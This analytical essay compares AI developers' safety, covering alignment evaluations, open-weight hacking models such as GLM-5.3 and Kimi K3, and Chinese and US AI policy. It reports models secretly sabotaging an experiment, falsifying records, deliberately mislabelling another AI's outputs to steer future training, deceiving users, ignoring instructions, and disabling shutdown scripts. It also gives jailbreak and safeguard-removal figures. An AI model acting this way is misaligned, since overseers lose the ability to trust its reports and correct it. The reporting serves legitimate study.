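Google also did badly in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), which measured how often models took harmful actions on their own initiative. The rates ranged from 22% to 98%, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models were all above 85%. Larger Qwen models, and those trained to reason at length, misbehaved about as often overall as smaller ones, but in different ways.

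In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), AI auditors tested models from several companies in 181 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. xAI's Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but it had models from Google and OpenAI, as well as its own, score every transcript.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, shows how much a ranking can depend on the test. The study covered models from six developers in several new situations. In one, a research agent objects to an experiment its team has decided to run and can secretly change the code so that the experiment does nothing. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to alter records that show a suspicious payment to himself.

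In a third test, a model has to label whether another AI followed its operator's instructions. The other AI has refused to help with something on moral grounds, such as mass surveillance, so the correct label is "non-compliant". The researchers tell the model that its company will use examples labelled "non-compliant" to train future models not to refuse in such cases. The model could therefore help keep future models refusing by giving the wrong label.

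| Behaviour | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly sabotaged the experiment | 0% | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Altered records to hide the payment | 5% | 65% | 30% | 100% |
| Gave the wrong label | 74% | 11% | 1% | 12% |

A different company's model did worst in each test. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these results as a ranking, because they were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some. They ran the first two tests only 20 times per model. The labelling test used a Claude model's refusals on issues related to Claude models' values, and other companies' models might give false labels when different values are at stake.

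The labelling result still matters for the urgency argument, because developers use AI to help train and monitor other AI. Mythos, the model that put Anthropic in front, gave the wrong label 86% of the time. When the researchers said the opposite label would count against a model in training, the rate fell to 17%, so Mythos was mostly choosing labels for their effect on future models. A leader that relied on such a model to check its next system could get false reports about the behaviour it wanted to correct. A precise definition of the labels cut Mythos's wrong labels to 7%, mainly because the model then declined to give a label at all.

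Deliberately chosen failures cannot show which company's models behave best overall. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models and found that those that did well in one category of alignment tended to do well in the others. Broad tests such as *AM-Bench* and *Petri 2.0* are therefore a better guide, and Anthropic and OpenAI did well in both. Their good grades for safety practice seem to go with better-behaved models, but Google's results show that a company can have a respectable safety framework and still release a model that often misbehaves.

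Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In *Petri 2.0*, recent Claude models remarked much more often than Gemini 3 Pro that they were being tested, so Claude's good results may exaggerate how well it behaves in ordinary use. But in the sabotage test, Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected an evaluation in 12 of 20 runs, more often than any other model, and still did worst.

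## What followers did as they neared capabilities the leader had restricted

A fairer comparison looks at what each developer did when it reached the same dangerous ability, which became possible for hacking in 2026. That spring, Anthropic built a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to everyone. By the end of the summer, a Chinese follower had published the weights of a model that was nearly as good. This case is weaker evidence about how followers would handle misaligned AI, because the danger is mostly misuse.

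### How Anthropic and OpenAI limited access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers never intended, such as giving an attacker control of the computer. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), the company expected other models to gain this ability soon. So it gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

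Anthropic was using its lead to act before followers arrived, in line with the urgency argument, but finding bugs risked far less than a pivotal act would. It doesn't stop anyone from building dangerous AI, and it requires little trust in the model because a programmer can check each bug the model finds.

OpenAI, the nearest follower, made a similar jump the same month with GPT-5.5. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, later gave GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview a set of difficult hacking puzzles. GPT-5.5 solved 71% and Mythos Preview 66%, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), though GPT-5.5 was clearly worse at building exploits. OpenAI behaved much like the leader, Anthropic. It sold GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to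 register before using their most capable hacking models.

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a stronger model with safeguards meant to make it suitable for the public. Within days a US government order, later lifted, limited access to Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the order, when customers had a new reason to want a model that nobody could take away from them. Part of the difference between the two companies that month was therefore due to the US government rather than Anthropic's caution.

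### How far behind the open-weight models were

By 16 June anyone could download GLM-5.2. Two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Graphistry also suspected that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from American models. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, went further and said that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs.

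GLM-5.2 had not matched Mythos Preview at exploiting bugs. CAISI used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built around 41 recent bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the bug, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

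The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, expressed such differences in performance as a time lag. For each open-weight model, it looked for closed models that performed about as well and compared the release dates. It published the results in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The first test consisted of 70 short tasks. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

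The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks and a model may stall because it is bad at long tasks rather than at hacking.

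AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. An attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

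AISI treats the lag as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can use the same abilities without the leader's safeguards. It warned that its results did not show whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### What GLM-5.2 would and would not do

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards, with mixed results. The model refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. Publicly known tricks for getting around refusals did not help much, and often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which require building an exploit but state no harmful intent. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

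GLM-5.2 was better at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent will read. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks and none succeeded. CAISI also used software to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as American closed models. A company has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking because the victim is its customer, whereas the victims of an exploit or a biological weapon are usually strangers.

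SaferAI, the nonprofit that also rates companies' safety frameworks, found fewer refusals than CAISI did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking or biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. The results may differ because CAISI's 30 requests were openly malicious, whereas many security tasks look the same whether an attacker or a defender sets them.

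Because of that ambiguity, refusals can also do harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American models' safeguards kept them from helping the company investigate. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

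GLM-5.2's release is fairly weak evidence that Z.ai was less careful than Anthropic, because Anthropic had been selling Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking, to the public since February. But Anthropic could still watch for misuse, close accounts and improve its filters, options Z.ai gave up when it published GLM-5.2's weights.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested it between those dates. The next table combines results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals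 would not hide what the models could do.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |

The most serious result on ExploitBench is an exploit that lets the attacker run any code. Kimi K3 produced one for none of the 41 bugs, while the leading American models produced one for 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may be greater than the threat.

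But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. An attacker who can keep retrying does not need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. One success is too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate well, and the simulated network was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

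Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the exploits or attacks in these tests. Moonshot published the weights as promised, under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* calls restrictive. The licence may deter law-abiding businesses, but criminals can download the weights and ignore it.

### GLM-5.3 comes close to the restricted model

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. Z.ai limited the model's most sensitive hacking functions to partners and verified users, under what KrASIA describes as a "trusted access" programme. The company acknowledged that it could not control how people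 changed or used the model once the weights were public.

For two weeks, Z.ai did roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. Anthropic had waited about two months after Mythos Preview before offering the public a model at least as capable, and it kept that model on its own servers behind safeguards.

Z.ai wrote in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model of the same name, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company did more of the later stages of training. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. In one test of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within six hours, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

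Anthropic had been surprised by Mythos too, but it had no earlier example to learn from. Z.ai had four months' warning that hacking skills could grow quickly and still deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. That training also had a defensive purpose. Z.ai launched a code-scanning service the same day and says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

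Scores on ExploitBench show how quickly the open-weight models improved:

| Model | Announced in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Initial access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 57% | Trusted defenders only |
| GLM-5.2 | June | 21% | Weights public within days |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32% | Moonshot's servers, with weights to follow within two weeks |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54% | Partners and verified users, with weights to follow after about two weeks |

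The first three scores come from the government institutes and the last from Z.ai, so they are only roughly comparable. Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are two to three points higher than CAISI's, too small a difference to affect the overall comparison. If GLM-5.3's score is about right, an open-weight model took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. That is at the short end of the lag AISI had measured, even though Mythos Preview had been a large jump. By then, though, the leaders had advanced further, and Z.ai's table lists Fable 5 at 78% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76.5%.

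Developers' own tests can overstate how capable their models are. DeepSeek's results in April implied that its V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models, but CAISI found a lag of about eight months across a wider set of tests it had chosen in advance. It therefore matters that others besides its developer tested GLM-5.3.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main results. In 410 attempts at the V8 bugs, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero on the second set of tasks, which Anthropic took as a sign that GLM-5.3 had crossed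 a threshold.

In another test, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues also tested whether simple techniques could get past the models' safeguards. The techniques worked on GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time, but did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards" and had significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they accept that defenders can use the model too.

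Anthropic competes with Z.ai and would gain from rules against powerful open-weight models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a wider dispute between Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia and wants more open American models; both men have money at stake.

Anthropic's interest in the result hardly matters for its finding that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, since Z.ai had already said so and CAISI had ranked it first among open-weight models at hacking twelve days earlier. The comparison of safeguards deserves more suspicion, because Anthropic chose the techniques and has had every opportunity to defend Claude against those it knows. Other companies' closed models can have much weaker safeguards than Claude. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways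 around the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the companies can still fix these weaknesses.

In October, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular first saw similar progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. As in AISI's tests, the lag seems longer for long attacks than for single exploits.

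Irregular also found a small case of misalignment. In separate tests, it told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code it had memorised, because that would let it identify planted bugs without looking for them. The model repeatedly reproduced the code anyway and gave correct answers. A company that judged it only on its answers might reward it for breaking the rules. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code, so the result does not show that the follower's model was worse in this respect.

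So far, little of the harm that Anthropic warned about has been found. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert considers this a reason to doubt calls to ban open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, since criminals had a strong incentive to use a free model with weak safeguards. But a month is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private computer.

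### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot took a different approach with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. The model was a version of Kimi K3 with much more late-stage training. Moonshot promised on its product site, Kimi, to release the weights by 4 November.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot handled the model's hacking ability. The company noticed the ability growing during training and traced it to security-related text in the general data used midway through training and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

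It then compared the filtered model with an unfiltered version. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one 81.0%. Filtering doubled the failure rate, but an attacker with the filtered model would still succeed about four times out of five. Kimi K3.1 Pro also remained better at these tasks than Kimi K3.

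Moonshot ran this comparison itself on a private test, so it is less reliable than the government evaluations. It still counts against the idea that followers do not care about misuse, because Moonshot gave up some performance in a skill that many customers want and published a figure showing how little the measure achieved. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, so the company may also have been thinking of its regulators.

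Moonshot also says it tries not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). It says Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot argues that hacking ability should spread gradually, and that open-weight models help organisations check old software that few people inspect.

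The rule has two weaknesses. It compares models only by ability and doesn't account for how easily people can remove their safeguards. Vonk says removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The rule also has no fixed limit. Each time Anthropic or OpenAI releases a better model, the rule allows Moonshot to release a more dangerous one three months later. If every follower adopted the rule, how soon attackers got each new ability would depend largely on when the leaders released their models.

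### Why the followers released what they did

Three explanations each fit part of what happened. Z.ai and Moonshot may have been less worried about misuse than Anthropic, their businesses may depend on publishing weights, or their models may have been too weak to need the restrictions Anthropic imposed.

The best explanation for the June and July releases is that the models were less capable than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored far below it on ExploitBench, and Anthropic had not placed the same restrictions on its own models that were about as capable as these two. A developer as careful as Anthropic might also have released them to the public, though perhaps without publishing the weights. This explanation does not work for GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview in the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

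Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities after Anthropic's warning, and it had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Less concern about misuse would explain both. But Z.ai also delayed its best model by two weeks and brought in outside testers, which it would not have done if it had no concern. Some of this apparent concern may have been advertising, since customers who hear that a model is dangerously good at hacking also learn that it is good at finding bugs.

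Business models explain much of the remaining difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai all limited the most dangerous functions to vetted users while their models were on their own servers. But Z.ai goes on to publish its models' weights, and the others do not. Free weights make a model cheap to run and easy to adapt, which helps a small company win users from larger ones. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but by July 2026 investors valued it at $65 billion, about ten times its value when it first sold shares in January. It has good reason to keep publishing weights, because it must meet the expectations behind that valuation.

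Publishing weights is still a choice, and a developer's commercial reasons for it do not reduce the harm to the victim of an attack. But the right remedy depends on those reasons. If Z.ai did not believe in the danger, better evidence might change its behaviour. If it published GLM-5.3 because its business depends on open weights, changing its behaviour may take a law or another source of income. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk apply to some closed models but not, so far, to open-weight ones. If the commercial explanation is correct, open-weight models need those reviews more than closed ones do.

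Z.ai took less care with GLM-5.3 than Anthropic had with Mythos Preview, but the risk also depends on when the model was released. By the end of August, defenders had had four months to use Mythos Preview to find flaws, and the public could use stronger closed models with safeguards. Releasing the same weights in April would probably have done more damage. But GLM-5.3 gave attackers nearly the same ability with nobody watching, which no closed model offered. Whether defenders' head start made up for that depends on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities software owners had fixed and how many similar flaws remain.

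These releases support the claim that the least careful of many followers will be less careful than the leader. They are weaker evidence that followers in general will be. OpenAI kept control of its models and Moonshot weakened one of its own, but neither could undo Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro could protect people only from capabilities that GLM-5.3 lacked.

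## Whether foreign states would be less careful

The Chinese government has legal and other means of keeping companies from publishing model weights (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). It allowed the open-weight releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026, so officials evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. How careful a Chinese developer is therefore depends partly on how careful its government is.

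A state can also be a follower itself, if its army or intelligence service builds a powerful system or takes one over from a company. There is much less evidence about these cases because governments keep such work secret.

### What Chinese law requires

Companies in China must put public AI services through a government security review and register them before launch, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). The main rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the government or split the country.

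Under a technical standard from February 2024, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those it is asked. Of the 31 risks listed in the standard, eight are about political or otherwise forbidden content, and most of the rest are about discrimination, unfair business practices and personal rights. Developers should also watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon, but none of the 31 risks is specifically about these dangers.

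A model could therefore do well on the required tests by avoiding questions about party leaders and still help someone break into a hospital's computers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to the state's idea of AI safety. Censorship doesn't count as care here, because it does nothing to lower the chance of a catastrophe. But it may make care easier to impose later, since a government that already reviews every public chatbot can add a test for hacking or biological weapons without first creating a regulator.

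The 2023 rules also don't cover systems that a company builds and uses only internally. A misaligned AI could cause harm while in internal use, before anyone had to register it.

### What officials say about losing control

Chinese regulators have been writing about AI escaping human control since 2024. In a safety framework published that September, they wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A second version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

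The third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, treats part of this as already happening. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from evaluators or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or manage. The framework says that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models and that nobody can update every copy, which is the main objection to the release of GLM-5.3.

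The framework is guidance, not law, and it calls innovation the "first task". But guidance can become binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, thought its second version might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines for AI agents. These require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

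At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping (2026) called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then said that laws, monitoring and emergency plans should keep AI "always under human control", and ended by urging measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, a specialist in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, knows of no earlier time when Xi spoke specifically about losing control of AI. She doubts that he meant what alignment researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

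Two months later Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six dangers from AI. He put political security first, warning that hostile forces could use AI to spread rumours cheaply. The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, American technology controls and monopolies, automated decisions in public administration, and changes in warfare. None of the six headings is about AI acting against its developers' wishes. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that Chen's remedy was stronger party leadership and better monitoring, not slower development. A major state-affiliated think tank did discuss loss of control over AGI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

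Lee argues that the American debate is between safety and speed, while the debate among Chinese officials is mostly between control and speed. The security ministry and the internet regulator want control, and the economic ministries want businesses to adopt AI quickly. Researchers who study catastrophic risk have less power than either group.

But their influence may be growing. Xiaomeng Lu, another contributor to the forum, says that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of large models as a distant concern when Chinese models lagged, and began to take it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. If she is right, this follower has become more careful as it caught up, which is the opposite of what the urgency argument requires. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reports that Beijing has come to see the dangers differently partly because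 of the hacking ability of the leader's own models. Lu is unsure whether the new rhetoric will lead to action.

### What Chinese companies and institutes have promised

Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Z.ai had not done so by June 2026, but neither had Mistral, a French signatory.

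In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge that covers safety testing. One researcher called it "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. But companies can easily agree on paper, and outsiders cannot check much of what they did afterward. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for catastrophic risks but does not publish the results. Lee thinks Chinese developers worry more about breaking the rules on political content, because that could put them out of business long before any catastrophe.

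Research institutes have gone further. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a risk framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines" that no model should cross. In February 2025 several institutions launched a network that they present as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to a second report from the Carnegie Endowment (2025). CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, now invites companies to register their models for safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

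Better testing has not yet led to safer models. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Headlines in its *AI Safety in China* also report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a new safety department and that Concordia AI's risk indices rose severalfold that summer.

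### The pressure to match a rival

Mythos gave China a reason to hurry as well as a warning. In June Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own version, according to *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026). He wanted it as a deterrent, like the weapons nuclear states hold against one another. Project Glasswing had given more than 40 organisations access to Mythos, but no Chinese ones. Zhou complained that Americans could use it to look for flaws in Chinese systems while China could not even see it.

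Zhou sells security software, so he has a commercial interest in raising alarm. But his argument shows how a precaution in one country can look like a threat in another. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos gave its nearest foreign rivals a new reason to build an equivalent.

China's military shows little sign of restraint either. Lee finds hardly any support for restraint in the army's published doctrine, which has for years treated using AI in war as a goal. Martin reports that leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen's article did not discuss China's own hacking.

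The Chinese government's economic plans also favour speed, but of a less dangerous kind. Its "AI Plus" programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Quickly putting existing AI into factories and phones can cause many accidents without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft applies to installing restricted models on computers abroad but does not apply to foreigners using them over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve defence, government or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies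 in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that officials cited a risk of "misuse and abuse". Analysts in Global Times, a state newspaper, put more weight on keeping core technology in the country. The contents of the draft fit that second purpose better, since training a model on state secrets does not make it more useful to criminals. Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases.

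China may still adopt a stricter policy on open-weight models. Officials may sort them into tiers by risk, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that China might, like the United States, come to find such models too dangerous to release. Webster thinks that hacking of Chinese targets could lead China to that view, but that dissidents using open models probably won't, because the state already watches its internet closely. If China did withhold models to protect itself from hacking, it would protect foreigners too, since nobody can publish weights that work only against other countries.

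### The United States by the same test

American federal law does not require a company to register an AI model or test it before release. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Members of Congress have since proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer.

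The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These promises are more relevant to catastrophic risk than China's content tests are, but they are not legally binding. The binding American rules come from states such as California and New York.

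The two presidents' statements give no reason to think the United States is the more careful country. In September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, though by November he said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. When Amodei and others called for a slowdown that autumn, Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" and China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but not on a slowdown.

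Both governments have also restricted foreigners' access to their AI. The American order that briefly limited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens was stricter in one way than China's draft, which would still let foreigners use restricted models online.

China requires more of companies before a public launch, the United States has obtained more specific promises about safety, and neither country requires companies to show that their AI is not misaligned. The leading American companies take far more precautions than the Chinese ones, but mostly by choice. If the American government took over the leader's project, as some people expect in a crisis, nothing in the government's record suggests that it would keep the company's precautions.

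China's secrecy is a better reason for worry than its rules. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. A Chinese developer whose model had escaped could face similar pressure to keep quiet, and then neither China's leaders nor anyone abroad would learn from the accident. American companies hide things too, but reporters, courts and former employees make that harder.

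### Sagan and Waltz on new nuclear states

Political scientists had a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz set out the two sides in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995).

Sagan argued that even if a president wants perfect safety, the soldiers and officials who handle the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and cover up mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he had documented a series of near-accidents in the American forces, several during the Cuban missile crisis. He expected new nuclear states to have the same problems and some extra ones. They might be unable to afford good safety devices, and outside experts could not criticise the design of a weapon built in secret. Neighbours a few minutes apart by missile would have little time to check a false alarm, and rebels could seize the weapons in a coup. Sagan cited an unfinished Iraqi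 bomb design that UN inspectors thought might go off if it fell from a desk.

Waltz replied that a state with few weapons can guard them closely, and that the prospect of retaliation makes even reckless rulers careful. A few weapons that could survive an attack are enough to deter an enemy, so a new nuclear state doesn't need the huge forces on constant alert that caused many of the superpowers' accidents. He had written in 1981 that many Westerners who feared nuclear weapons in poor countries seemed to regard the people there as "lesser breeds without the law".

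The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson developed that charge in *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999). He examined four common claims about Third World countries: that they are too poor for nuclear weapons, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe, and that their governments are too immature to be trusted with them. He argued that each claim also applied to the established nuclear powers, whose experts noticed these faults only in others. He wanted people who fear the spread of nuclear weapons to judge their own country's weapons in the same way, and was not arguing that more countries should have the bomb.

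Gusterson exposes a double standard, but this doesn't settle whether new nuclear states are less safe. A prejudiced prediction may still come true, and Sagan's prediction doesn't depend on prejudice, since he drew most of his evidence of bad organisation from the United States.

### The accident records

The Pentagon has listed 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps towards detonation, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented a disaster. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium, and after the Greenland crash the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The Soviet record is less complete, but several Soviet submarines sank with nuclear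 weapons on board.

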